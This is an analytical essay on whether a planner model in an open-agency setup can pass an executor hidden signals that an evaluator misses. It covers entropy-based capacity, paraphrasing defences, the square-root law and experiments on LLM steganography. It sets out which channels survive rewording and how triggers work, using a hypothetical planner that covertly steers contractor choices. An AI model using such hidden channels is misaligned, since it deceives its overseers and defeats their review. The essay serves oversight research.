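# Hidden signals in AI-written plans: can a planner pass an executor a message that the evaluator does not see?

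## How planner, evaluator and executor divide the work, and what a hidden signal would be

A hidden signal in an AI-written plan is information that the system carrying out the plan can use but the reader who approved it cannot read. This is steganography, which means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary so that its existence goes unnoticed. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) retells an early example from Herodotus, in which the Greeks learned of Xerxes' hostile intentions from a message hidden under the wax of a writing tablet.

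Some proposals for using powerful models safely split a job among separate systems that pass along written plans. One model, the planner, writes a plan. An evaluator, which can be a model or a person, reads the plan and approves or rejects it. An executor, which can be a model or an ordinary program, carries out the approved plan. People keep control through the evaluation step, which gives them little control if the executor finds information in the plan that the evaluator misses.

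### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, calls this kind of arrangement an open agency. He contrasts it with an older picture of AI risk, in which a single powerful agent has its own goals, makes plans and acts on them. That agent's plans are internal and in effect secret, and people may be unable to interpret them.

In an open agency, people state a goal as a prompt, perhaps with a budget and a rough sketch of the plan they expect. Generative models respond with many different proposals, most of which are discarded. Diverse critics, working independently, compare the proposals and help select one. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small increments, within schedules and budgets, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan along the way. Drexler's later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting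 AI*, gives the choice of plan to humans, with competing AI systems as their advisers.

He has large jobs in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He thinks a single agent does well enough for driving a car or playing a board game. But a small version of the pattern is already common, as when someone asks a model for travel options, picks one, and lets the system make the reservations.

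Bounded tasks and independent critics provide part of the safety. Much of the rest depends on the plan being a document outside the model that wrote it, where others can check it. Drexler writes in a footnote that plan descriptions are "of necessity interpretable as actions by downstream components", meaning the executors, but only that they "(with caveats) may also be interpretable by humans".

A hidden signal would be in the part of a plan that executors understand "of necessity" but that people only "may" understand. If an executor cannot follow a plan, the job fails and somebody notices, but the job can run smoothly even when the evaluator has understood only part of the plan. Ordinary use therefore weeds out plans that executors cannot read, while finding plans that people cannot read takes deliberate checking. Drexler's remedy is that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for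 rejection". This addresses plans that look obscure, but a plan can also read clearly and still carry an extra message.

Drexler also warns that dividing the labour does not mean each part is simple. The open agency model describes roles, and large, very capable models could fill any or all of them. An executor may therefore be able to pick up a subtle pattern in a text, and the design does not rule out the same model writing the plan and later carrying it out. Drexler expects collusion among such systems to be fragile under conditions that designers can arrange, including constrained communication, but the executor still has to receive the plan.

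A comment on *The Open Agency Model*, the essay in which Drexler proposed the design, raises a broader objection. The commenter argues that even if every part is well aligned, the whole can drift towards outcomes nobody wanted, as companies made up of good people sometimes do, and that the goals of many-part systems are not always easy to change. The commenter concludes that we have to analyse concrete architectures in detail. The handover of a plan from planner to executor is small enough to analyse in this way.

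### The prisoners' problem

The standard model of hidden communication comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who posed it in 1983. Two accomplices in separate prison cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will stop the exchange if anything looks suspicious. Each letter must therefore look innocent to the warden and still tell the other prisoner what to do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) still begins its definitions with this story.

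Simmons had arms control in mind. Anderson and Petitcolas explain that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for instance, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might secretly transmit more information than agreed. The application was classified at the time, and the prison story was a ruse to get academics interested in it.

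In an open agency, the planner is like the prisoner who writes the message, the executor is like the prisoner who reads it, and the evaluator is like the warden. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes language models in the same three roles, under different names.

| In the prison | In an open agency | In the terms of Anwar and colleagues |
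|---|---|---|
| Prisoner who writes | Planner | Sender |
| Prisoner who reads | Executor | Receiver |
| Warden | Evaluator | Auditor |
| Letter | Plan | Message |
| Secret the prisoners share | Code | Encoding scheme |
| Escape instructions | Payload | Hidden content |

The code is the rule, shared by planner and executor, that links features of the text to a hidden meaning. The payload is the hidden message, measured in bits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* formally defines a steganographic system as three procedures: one generates a key that both sides share, one uses the key to embed a message in innocent-looking content, and one extracts the message.

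The executor needs to recover only some information about the payload the planner sent. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) expresses this condition as *I*(*m*; *m̂*) > 0 and also requires that the transmission stay undetectable. Here *m* is the payload, *m̂* is the receiver's reconstruction of it, and *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one tells you about the other.

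Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas cryptography hides only its content. A block of encrypted text in a plan would keep its content secret, but any sensible evaluator would reject the plan. As in cryptography, Anderson and Petitcolas assume that the warden knows the method in use, so the prisoners' safety depends entirely on a secret key. Similarly, an evaluator may know that the order of steps in a plan could hold a message and still not know what any particular order means.

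The prison analogy is imperfect in two ways. A warden can forbid all letters, but an evaluator that rejects every plan stops all the work. The prisoners were also accomplices with a shared aim before their arrest. A planner and an executor may have no shared past or aim, so whether they would cooperate is a separate question.

### How a fully readable message can carry more

An evaluator can read and understand every word of a plan and still miss a message in it. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a small example, a channel in which every message has two enciphered forms that decipher to the same text. The monitor deciphers whichever form arrives, finds the text he expected, and concludes that the message conceals nothing, which Simmons remarks is technically right. But the receiver can also work out which form the sender used, and that gives him one extra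 bit, enough for a yes or a no.

The extra bit comes from spare capacity in the system. In Simmons's original scheme, a message carries *m* bits of open content and *r* bits that prove it is genuine. To pass ℓ hidden bits, the sender takes them from the proof, which shrinks to *r* − ℓ bits, and leaves the open content unchanged. Simmons then found digital signature schemes in which about a third of the bits in a signed message served no purpose. He called these bits "wasted", and by using them he could send as much hidden information as open information.

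A plan has this kind of slack wherever the planner could have written something else that would have worked equally well. Some of the slack comes from wording choices, which leave the planned actions the same. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, an essay on models that reason in text, calls this freedom the "null space" of natural language and gives the example of the many ways to say that one is hungry. Wording choices also include word order, punctuation and sentence structure. The rest of the slack comes from content choices, where different actions, orderings, tools or values change what the executor does but look equally good to the evaluator.

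It is unclear which of these a model would use. One reader of the essay argued that information is easier to hide in content, because the training penalties that keep a model close to ordinary language punish odd grammar more than they punish a shift in ideas. The essay's author replied that experiments would have to settle the question. The essay also argues that text can carry hidden information without any intention to deceive, because training that rewards good results can favour any pattern in the text that helps produce them.

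### Wardens who read and wardens who rewrite

So far the warden has only read the letters. Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish this passive warden from an active one, who also alters them. Postal censors in the twentieth century acted as active wardens when they deleted lovers' X's from letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments. One censor changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The new wording preserved the telegram's apparent meaning but removed a hidden one that the recipient expected.

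An evaluator that can only approve or reject is a passive warden. To have an active one, the designers must add something that alters the plan before the executor receives it, such as a paraphraser, a trusted model that rewrites the plan. Motwani and colleagues make the same distinction between systems that monitor AI agents. Passive monitors read the channel, and some can also inspect the agents' internal states, while active monitors can also insert their own messages.

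The active warden's great advantage is that he can rewrite every letter without first having to find a hidden message. If the slack separates cleanly from the content, and the warden understands the medium as well as the prisoners do, then according to Anderson and Petitcolas he can replace all of the slack with noise and may block the channel completely. If the slack does not separate cleanly, he risks spoiling the letter. Their example is a short story whose hidden message consists of the places it mentions and their order. Changing the adjectives would leave the message intact, so the warden would have to change the places, which means reworking the plot.

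### The archive plan

The example used throughout is a company that wants to move its archive to new storage. The planner writes a ten-step plan of about four thousand characters (4 KB). Five of the steps don't depend on one another, so they can go in any order. At three points the planner has to choose among four equally good options, such as four file-copying tools. Two settings, such as the number of files to move in one batch, have ten acceptable values each. These are all content choices, and the planner also has wording choices to make in the plan's sentences.

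The plan cannot settle everything in advance. The executor will have to hire outside contractors, and its instruction in the approved text is to take the best offer each time. Sometimes two offers will be nearly equal, and the hidden signal is an instruction to favour one particular contractor in those cases.

The example is deliberately undramatic. No step of the plan does any damage, and each later decision is defensible because the favoured contractor's offer was about as good as the other. But the company repeatedly fails to get an impartial choice, for a reason that appears nowhere in the plan it approved.

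### Two failures that are not hidden signals

A plan can get past an evaluator and do harm without any steganography. If step seven of the archive plan openly awards ties to the contractor in question, an evaluator who is tired or short of time may overlook it. Or the evaluator may notice the preference but approve it because the planner has added a skilful but misleading argument that this contractor is the most reliable in the business.

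Drexler discusses both dangers in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). On overlooked harm, he concedes that effective human oversight is not enough by itself, since systems that give people what they think they want can still produce bad outcomes. His remedies include thorough reporting of a proposal's risks and models of what people would object to, which can flag a plan's likely bad effects. These remedies work on information already in the plan, so a second critic may well notice what the first one missed.

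Drexler traces persuasion to how developers score the adviser. An adviser scored on the results of its advice gains from getting that advice accepted, since rejected advice has no results. Its score is roughly the probability of acceptance multiplied by the value of the result. Drexler proposes scoring only the value of the result *given* that the client accepts the advice. The probability of acceptance then no longer affects the score, so the adviser is not rewarded for manipulating the client. He warns that competition may still favour advisers that tell clients what they like to hear.

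Neither remedy prevents a hidden signal. Adding critics does not help if they all read the plan without having the code. Drexler's scoring rule credits a planner for how well its plan performs after approval, so the planner gains nothing by making the plan appealing to the evaluator, but it might still gain by passing the executor a useful hint.

The cases differ in whether the executor needs information that the evaluator cannot read. In the archive example, one can imagine giving the approved plan to a different, equally competent executor that does not know about any code. The new executor will also favour the contractor if step seven does so openly or if the plan argues for the contractor at length, but it will treat close offers impartially if the preference exists only in a hidden signal. Anwar and colleagues base their formal definition on a comparison of this kind.

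"Cannot read" has to mean more than "did not notice", or every careless approval would count as steganography. A tool in the plan might send all scanning work to the favoured contractor by default, without the evaluator knowing. This is an overlooked harm, because a simple script would cause it by following the steps without understanding them. The distinction is less clear when a phrase has a private meaning. If the plan says to "follow the usual practice" with contractors, and the planner and executor both take this to mean a practice the evaluator has never heard of, the evaluator can read the phrase without knowing what it means to them. By the test this is a hidden signal, although a careful evaluator could expose it by asking what the usual practice is.

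### Three conditions

The signal in the archive plan can have an effect only if the plan has room for it, the executor can decode it, and the executor acts on it.

The room for a hidden signal depends on how many different plans the planner could have sent without raising objections. In the archive plan, the planner can vary the order of steps, the options, the settings and the wording. If the company required a single order for the steps, a single tool for each job and fixed sentences throughout, the planner would have nothing left to vary.

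To decode a hidden message, the executor must share a code with the planner, and the features that carry the message must still be present when the executor receives the plan. A planner can encode a message in the order of the steps, but an executor that lacks the rule for reading that order cannot decode it. Motwani and colleagues point out that sender and receiver must agree on a set of possible messages and on how to encode and decode them, without openly communicating about it. The executor must also be able to apply the rule. A conventional program that only runs the ten steps cannot do this unless somebody built the rule into it.

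An executor that has decoded the signal might disregard or report it instead of acting on it. To act on it, the executor also needs a decision it can influence, which in the archive example is the close choice between two offers. If a person made those decisions, or if a fixed rule broke every tie, the executor could know which contractor the planner preferred and still be unable to favor it. Anwar and colleagues make a related point about steganography in general. People and systems hide messages to achieve something, so the value of a hidden message must eventually show in what the receiver does.

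The three conditions call for different kinds of evidence. Researchers can establish how much room a plan has for a hidden message by counting alternatives, without running a model. Finding out whether models can decode a message takes experiments, but an experiment that gives both models the code provides little evidence about whether they would have arrived at one unaided. Nor does a model's ability to decode a message when told to show that it would favour the contractor when nobody asked.

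## How much hidden information a plan can carry

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among four equally likely options carries two bits, a choice among eight carries three, and a choice among *N* carries log₂(*N*). If the evaluator would accept the archive plan with either of two steps first, the planner could answer one yes-or-no question for the executor through its choice of first step.

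In real text, some options are much likelier than others. After the words "copy the files to the new", a language model might give "storage" a 97% chance and three other words 1% each. Entropy measures the information in an uneven choice like this. For each option with probability *p*, take log₂(1/*p*), which is large for surprising options and close to zero for expected ones, and then average over the options:

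*H* = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

A choice among four equally likely words has 2 bits of entropy. The uneven choice has only 0.24 bits, because the model nearly always writes "storage" and a reader learns little from seeing it. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The entropy of a whole text is the sum of the average entropies at each token, given the text before it.

### Why entropy limits the payload

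Suppose an evaluator knows exactly how often an honest planner would write each possible plan. To avoid detection by this evaluator, a planner with something to hide must write each plan as often as an honest planner would. If an honest planner would write any of sixteen plans equally often, the planner can assign a different message to each, which gives a payload of 4 bits. The payload is zero if an honest planner would always write the same plan, however long that plan is.

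The same limit holds when the odds are uneven. The executor works out the payload from the plan and the code, so it cannot learn more than the plan contains. If the payload *m* consists of *k* random bits, and the executor always recovers it from the text *T*, then

*k* = *I*(*m*; *T* | code) ≤ *H*(*T*)

and the need to look ordinary fixes *H*(*T*) at the entropy of honest text.

A language model can hide a paragraph of English in another text of the same length without breaking this limit, because a model can guess much of the paragraph, which therefore contains few bits for its length. In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2025) hid a paragraph criticising Julius Caesar inside a recipe for roast boar with the same number of tokens. When they hid a hash instead, a string of 32 random-looking characters, the recipe came out as gibberish.

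Their recipes and speeches were not perfectly ordinary either. In a test on Reddit posts cut to 85 tokens, the language model Llama 3 8B gave the disguised texts probabilities within the range of real posts, but lower on average than the posts they concealed. A model can usually pick out the original, even though a person finds both texts plausible. The entropy limit therefore holds strictly only against an evaluator who knows how probable each phrasing is. A person reading a single plan will accept many phrasings that a model would rate as improbable, so a planner may be able to hide more information from that person than the entropy suggests.

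### How much entropy models' texts have

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured the entropy of answers from Llama 2 7B, a small chat model. Its answers to general requests averaged 1,274 characters and about 783 bits, and its answers to mathematics questions averaged 807 characters and 521 bits. Both come to a little over 0.6 bits per character. At that rate, the 4 KB archive plan would have roughly 2,500 bits of entropy.

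That figure is now mainly of historical interest, and newer measurements are lower. In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, Pang and Bai (2026) found 0.82 bits per token in ordinary text from Mistral v0.3 and 1.56 in text from Qwen2. Both models have about 7 billion parameters. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) also identifies the low entropy of modern models' predictions as a limit on hidden messages.

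Much of the decline comes from training. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, describe entropy by a branching factor, the effective number of next tokens a model is choosing among. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits per token. They found that alignment tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, typically divides the branching factor by two to five, a loss of 1 to 2.3 bits per token.

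The branching factor also depends on the kind of text. On science and mathematics exam questions, Yang and colleagues measured factors of 1.28 and 1.23 for two tuned models with 70 billion parameters. A smaller tuned model writing stories had a factor of 2.17. A plan probably falls between an exam answer and a story. The table applies these figures to a 4,000-character plan, assuming roughly four characters per token.

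| Model and text | Source | Bits per token | Bits in a 4 KB plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, general requests | Roger and Greenblatt | about 2.5 | about 2,500 |
| Qwen2, general requests | Pang and Bai | 1.56 | about 1,600 |
| Tuned model, stories | Yang and colleagues | 1.1 | about 1,100 |
| Mistral v0.3, general requests | Pang and Bai | 0.82 | about 800 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, exam questions | Yang and colleagues | 0.36 | about 360 |
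| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, exam questions | Yang and colleagues | 0.30 | about 300 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the requests differed between studies, and Yang and colleagues used sampling settings that discard the least likely tokens, which lowers their figures.

A plan's entropy also varies along its length. The branching factor usually falls as a model writes, because each sentence narrows what can sensibly follow. It rises again when something unexpected happens. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave models a task, a partial plan and a progress message. When the message reported an event that spoiled part of the plan, the models had more plausible ways to continue than when it reported normal progress, although the effect was small in heavily tuned models. A planner may therefore be able to hide more information when revising a plan after a setback than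 when writing the original.

A planner could in principle use nearly all of this entropy. In the scheme that Pang and Bai tested, the payload replaces the random numbers that normally determine which token the model writes, without changing the token probabilities. The scheme used 98% of the available entropy with Mistral and 99% with Qwen2, compared with 40% to 91% for seven earlier schemes and variants. A classifier trained to tell the resulting texts from ordinary ones did about as well as guessing. But the receiver must compute the same next-token probabilities as the sender, which in practice means running the same model on the same preceding text. The scheme also relies on an outside program to control the model's sampling, so these percentages don't measure how much a model could hide through its own writing.

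### Wording choices and content choices

These measurements count wording choices and content choices together, but one kind is easier to remove than the other. "Copy the files in batches of 200" and "Transfer the files 200 at a time" differ only in wording, whereas changing 200 to 300 is a content choice.

Most of the hidden bits in a plan come from its wording, since nearly every sentence can be phrased in several ways. Even a single letter can carry information. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* describes a method that hides several bits in one Arabic letter by varying its elongation, dots and spacing. But the executor doesn't need any particular phrasing, so someone can paraphrase the plan before the executor sees it. Roger and Greenblatt found that after paraphrasing, the encoding schemes they tested carried at most about 3 bits per KB.

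Content choices are harder to rewrite because a faithful rewrite has to preserve them. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of two successive function calls in a program. A reviewer may suspect that their order carries a message but not know the program well enough to tell whether swapping them would break it. Another of their examples is a large prime number chosen for a cryptographic system. A weaker model might recognise that the choice of number could conceal information but be unable to produce a suitable replacement.

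In steganography, this idea goes back at least to Craver's *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden* (1998). Craver wanted to let two prisoners communicate without having agreed on a secret beforehand, even though the warden could alter their letters. He added a second channel to the usual hidden one and called it supraliminal, meaning above the threshold of notice. The warden can see the information in this channel but cannot change it. Craver, Li and Yu, in *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, later gave the example of a very short message expressed as the subject of a picture. If the subject is a horse, it will still be recognizable after a warden adds a great deal of noise to the picture.

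The order of steps in a plan works in much the same way. The evaluator sees that scanning comes before labelling, and a paraphraser has to keep this sequence unless it can determine that the order does not matter.

*Public key steganography* objects that Craver assumes the sender can produce natural-looking content for any message, and that he argues only informally for the method's security. The assumption is demanding for pictures, because someone has to generate a convincing picture for every possible message. It is easier to meet in a plan with several interchangeable steps, since the planner only has to rearrange them. The method's security is harder to establish, because it depends on whether the arrangement looks like one an honest planner would have chosen.

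### Counting the archive plan

The content choices in the archive plan are few enough to count. Five steps can go in any order, which gives 5! = 120 arrangements, or 6.9 bits. Three choices among four tools give 4³ = 64 combinations, or 6 bits. Two settings with ten acceptable values each give 100 combinations, or 6.6 bits. That makes 120 × 64 × 100 = 768,000 different plans, and log₂(768,000) is a little over 19.5 bits.

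This is about 1% to 7% of the entropy estimates in the table above, but it survives rewording. The figure holds only if all 768,000 plans look equally good to the evaluator. Suppose instead that the evaluator knows one of the five steps should come before another, dislikes one tool in each group of four, and expects only four of the ten values for each setting.

| Source of freedom | All options look equally good | A choosier evaluator |
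|---|---|---|
| Order of five steps | 120 orders, 6.9 bits | 60 orders, 5.9 bits |
| Three choices of tool | 64 combinations, 6.0 bits | 27 combinations, 4.8 bits |
| Two settings | 100 combinations, 6.6 bits | 16 combinations, 4.0 bits |
| Whole plan | 768,000 plans, 19.5 bits | 25,920 plans, 14.7 bits |

The stricter evaluator would reject almost 97% of the plans, but the planner would lose only a quarter of its capacity. Capacity depends on the logarithm of the number of acceptable plans, so rejecting half of them removes just one bit. To leave the planner almost no capacity, the evaluator has to accept only one option for each choice, which is the aim of restricting the plan's format.

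An evaluator who has seen many plans can also notice habits. Suppose that honest planners list the five interchangeable steps in alphabetical order nine times out of ten, and otherwise choose any of the remaining 119 orders at random. Every order is still acceptable in a single plan, but the entropy of the order falls from 6.9 bits to about 1.2. A planner that uses all 120 orders equally often will soon look unusual. Craver and colleagues likewise point out that schemes for hiding messages in a player's moves at poker or Go are undetectable only if the player normally makes those moves at random.

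The planner could send more information by choosing slightly worse options, such as a slower copying tool. The count of 19.5 bits excludes these options because their lower quality would give the evaluator a reason to reject the plan. How many bits they would add depends on how small a difference in quality the evaluator can detect.

### Triggers and instructions

What a 19.5-bit payload can achieve depends on what the planner and executor already share. If they have agreed on a signal for "favour the usual contractor when offers are close", the planner needs only one bit to turn that preference on or off. With *k* bits, it can select one of 2^*k* behaviours agreed beforehand. For example, it could use three bits to choose which of eight contractors to favour, or 19 bits to choose from more than 500,000 prepared instructions.

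In a trigger of this kind, nearly all of the information is in the code, and the plan only points to an entry in it. A tight limit on a plan's capacity therefore restricts how many behaviours the planner can choose among, but not how harmful each one is.

Roger and Greenblatt used a code of about this size to show that hidden information could steer a model. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to begin its answer with one of 18 harmless-looking introductions, depending on a date it had worked out from a user's biography. Choosing among 18 introductions conveys 4.2 bits. Using the information in its introduction, the model then gave the answer that matched the user's politics about 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly.

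A one-bit trigger could easily go off by accident, though, because every plan has some order of steps, so an honest plan would also seem to contain a message. If half of the possible plans meant "favour the contractor" and the other half meant "do nothing", an honest planner that chose freely would set off the trigger half the time. To make this rarer, the planner and executor could reserve part of the payload as a marker that a real message is present. A 10-bit marker would reduce accidental triggers to about 1 in 1,000 and leave the archive plan with 9.5 bits, enough to choose among 750 behaviours. Pang and Bai tested a scheme that, for a similar reason, adds 20 bits to each message so that the receiver can recognise the right decoding, with an error rate of around one in a million. The archive plan's content choices carry too few bits to hold that check.

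Spelling out a new instruction takes far more bits. "If two offers are nearly equal, pick Hartwell." has 46 characters, or 368 bits at the usual eight bits per character. Sending it would take nineteen archive plans at 19.5 bits each. The planner and executor could shorten it considerably by compressing the predictable words with a shared language model, but the contractor's name would still take many bits if the model gave it a low probability. A single plan's wording might have room for the whole sentence, but its content choices would not, even with good compression, unless the planner and executor had already agreed on most of what the sentence says.

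### Payloads over many plans

Small payloads add up when the same planner and executor work together repeatedly. A thousand plans with 19.5 bits each could carry 19,500 bits, or about 2,400 characters of uncompressed text, which is enough for a page of detailed instructions. A single large job could also involve many approved texts, because in Drexler's open agency the executors work in small increments and people revise the plan along the way.

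An executor can assemble a long message from several plans only if it keeps the earlier pieces in memory or can read the old plans. If it can do neither, the planner could still send it a separate short message with each plan, such as which contractor to favour on that job. Over a thousand jobs, sending one bit each time could influence a thousand decisions.

Spreading a payload over many objects is called batch steganography. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) describes it as a game in which the sender decides how much to hide in each object and the warden decides how to combine weak evidence from all of them into one verdict. An evaluator that judges each plan separately cannot combine evidence in this way. Whether the planner can keep sending at the same rate depends on how closely it can imitate an honest planner.

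### The square-root law

Suppose a planner faces many two-way choices, such as whether to scan files before or after labelling them. Honest planners scan first 60% of the time, but this planner assumes the split is even, so when it uses one of these choices to send a bit, it scans first only 50% of the time.

In 100 honest choices, about 60 will be scan-first, but chance will typically move the total up or down by about 5. If the planner uses 98 of the choices for its message, the expected total falls by 9.8, about twice the typical variation. An evaluator might be suspicious but could not be sure. In 10,000 choices, the typical variation is only about 49, so the planner can lower the expected total by at most 98 for the same risk of detection. That limits the message to 980 choices, only ten times as many as before, in a plan with a hundred times as many choices.

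Under the square-root law of steganographic capacity, a sender with an imperfect model of ordinary text can safely hide a payload "proportional to the square root of the space you have to hide it in", in Ker's words. The sender's errors add up in proportion to the payload, while the random variation that conceals them grows only with the square root of the amount of text. As *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) illustrates, four times the material lets a sender hide only twice as much at the same risk, so the safe rate per unit of text halves.

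Ker proves a simple version of the square root law for a message of *m* bits hidden among *n* independent random bits, where the altered bits have slightly different odds from the rest. If *m* grows faster than √*n*, a warden can detect the message as reliably as he likes by counting ones, once *n* is large enough. If *m* grows more slowly than √*n*, every possible detector eventually does little better than guessing. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the proof to sequences in which each element depends on the one before it, which is a little closer to language. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested the law on three real steganographic methods, and Ker reports that the detectors of the time performed as it predicts.

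Ker shows that the square-root law also requires the two sides to share a secret key that grows at least in proportion to the payload. A shorter key leaves too few possible hiding places, which a warden can exploit. So a planner and executor with a small fixed code could not rely even on the square-root rate as their messages grew.

The law does not apply to a perfectly secure scheme. If the planner in the example matched the 60% habit exactly, its errors would never build up. It could send about 0.97 bits with every choice indefinitely, so its total payload would grow in proportion to the amount of text. A sender can achieve this if it knows the exact odds of ordinary text. Otherwise, it can draw ordinary texts at random until one encodes the next part of the message. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford) uses this second approach to build a provably secure scheme,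 and shows that no secure scheme is possible unless the sender can sample ordinary messages. But the work roughly doubles with each extra bit in a draw, so sending 10 bits in one plan would mean writing about a thousand drafts.

Researchers disagree about whether square-root or proportional growth is realistic. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the square-root law "with a pinch of salt", since other respectable models of steganography allow proportional growth. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes one such exception to the sender being free to write the innocent material as well as alter it. Filler and colleagues thought perfect security was unlikely for photographs because neither side fully knows the statistics of the source. In *The square root law of steganography* (2017), Ker distinguishes the formal theorem from the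 rule of thumb, which he considers a robust guide for imperfect schemes.

A language model is unusual in that it computes the exact odds of its next token. A program with access to those odds can send hidden information at the proportional rate, as Pang and Bai's scheme does. A planner that hides a message through its choice of words has no such program. It would have to imitate its normal habits unaided, and if it made even small errors, the square-root law would apply. Hiding a message in the plan's content is similarly difficult, because the planner needs to know how often honest planners pick each tool or setting for that kind of job.

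A company with an imperfect planner therefore has a reason to keep its old plans and examine them together. If the planner hides the same amount in each plan, the evidence against it eventually outgrows the random variation, provided the company knows what honest plans look like. The number of plans this takes can't be calculated from the law alone, which gives only the rate of growth. The starting level depends on how far the planner's habits differ from normal. The law is little help against a trigger that the planner uses only once, because a single archive plan contains only a handful of content choices, too few to reveal a habit.

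## What language models have been able to encode and decode

A plan's capacity is only an upper limit on how much a planner can hide in it. To hide a message in its own writing, a planner must apply the code while keeping the text sensible and avoiding odd phrasing.

Most experiments on hiding messages in text have the same form. Researchers give one model, the encoder, an everyday question and a short secret message, and ask it to answer the question in a way that also conveys the message. A second model, the decoder, tries to recover the message. A third, the monitor, reads the answer without knowing the code and judges whether it looks suspicious. The encoder corresponds to the planner, the decoder to the executor, and the monitor to the evaluator. Because the researchers ask for the hidden message and usually supply the code, the results show what models can do when asked.

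### The first tests

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2024 tests by Motwani and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed on a secret at most 26% of the time. The same year, Mathew and colleagues got models to hide about 4.6 bits, enough to choose one of 24 options. Karpov and others reached 32 bits in an earlier paper, but the sender and receiver had to coordinate beforehand. For comparison, the content choices in the archive plan come to 19.5 bits.

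*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian et al., July 2025) found that the models it tested could not pass on short messages without a monitor noticing under standard conditions, but could with additional help. For example, in one of the study's prompts, which *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan et al., 2026) reused, the encoder and decoder know the same code, and the encoder can think step by step before it writes the answer.

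Zolkowski and colleagues also asked models to solve a simple maze while hiding their reasoning in other text. The models failed, which Karpov counts as evidence against an ability to reason in secret. These were older models that answered without reasoning at length first, so their failures are little evidence about current systems.

### Hiding a message and thinking in secret

Sending a hidden message is easier than reasoning in hidden text, because a model that already knows the message only has to embed it. To reason in secret, a model has to solve one problem while writing about another, and the hidden text has to help it reach the solution. Karpov tested these skills separately and gave each text three main scores.

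The first is for evading the monitor. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read only the question and the answer, and judged whether the answer contained hidden content. Its instructions were to look for messages in the structure of the text, but they did not specify which code the encoder had used.

The second score is for encoding. A program extracted the hidden message according to the code and compared it with the intended one:

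match = max(0, 1 − *d*/*n*)

Here *n* is the length of the intended message and *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the extracted message into the intended one. A ten-character message with two wrong characters scores 0.8.

The third is hidden-task accuracy, which is whether the model got the secret problem right. Each score can mislead on its own. A model can evade the monitor completely by ignoring the secret problem and just giving advice about breakfast, or it can get the right answer by working through the problem openly, without hiding anything.

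For the reasoning test, Karpov used arithmetic, equations and mazes. He adjusted the difficulty for each model so that it solved nearly all the problems when reasoning openly but failed most of them when it had to answer immediately. A covert success required a correct answer that the monitor did not catch, on a problem that the same model failed both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 full stops. The full stops were included because even meaningless tokens give a model more computation, so a correct answer might otherwise have come from the length of the text rather than its hidden content.

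The test covered five models: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Across 18 combinations of model and problem type, the covert success rate never exceeded 11%, and in most it was zero. The monitor tended to catch models that solved the secret problem, and those it missed had usually not solved it. Models did better with full stops than with hidden reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with full stops that it failed to solve covertly, and it solved none covertly that it failed to solve with full stops. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 14 problems only with full stops and 11 only covertly.

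Models did much better when they only had to embed something. Karpov gave 34 models a sequence of numbers and asked them to hide it in an answer to an everyday question, with each sentence standing for one digit. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, encoded 92% of the numbers correctly when it had four digits to hide, and got the whole sequence right 54% of the time. Its accuracy per number fell to 79% with eight digits, 46% with ten and 12% with fifty. Most of the difficulty came from numbers with more than one digit. When every number was a single digit, Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight without an error.

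That perfect score is stronger evidence of control over the text than of a large payload. The sequences in Karpov's examples rise in equal steps, and only three such sequences of eight single digits exist, starting at 0, 1 or 2. A receiver who knew this would need only the first digit. That limits the payload to 1.6 bits, although the encoder has to get eight sentences right to send it.

The monitor rarely flagged these messages. When Claude Opus 4.5 hid single digits, 97% of the numbers were correct, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the texts. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5.

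A model can score low on these tests because it refuses the task, even if it is able to do it. Claude Opus 4.7 returned empty answers in a preliminary test, so Karpov left it out of the reasoning experiment. GPT-5.2 refused the number task more than half the time, although in 6 of 644 trials it declined and then partly encoded the sequence anyway. A refusal is a good sign about how the model behaves under that prompt, but it doesn't show how well the model could have done the task.

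### A planner that thinks before it writes

For a planner, the embedding result matters more than the failure to reason covertly. The planner in the archive example can decide which contractor to favour before it writes the plan, so it only has to embed a message it already knows. Karpov switched off the models' internal reasoning wherever he could and excluded models that did not allow this, including recent Gemini models. His negative result therefore has little bearing on a planner that can reason privately.

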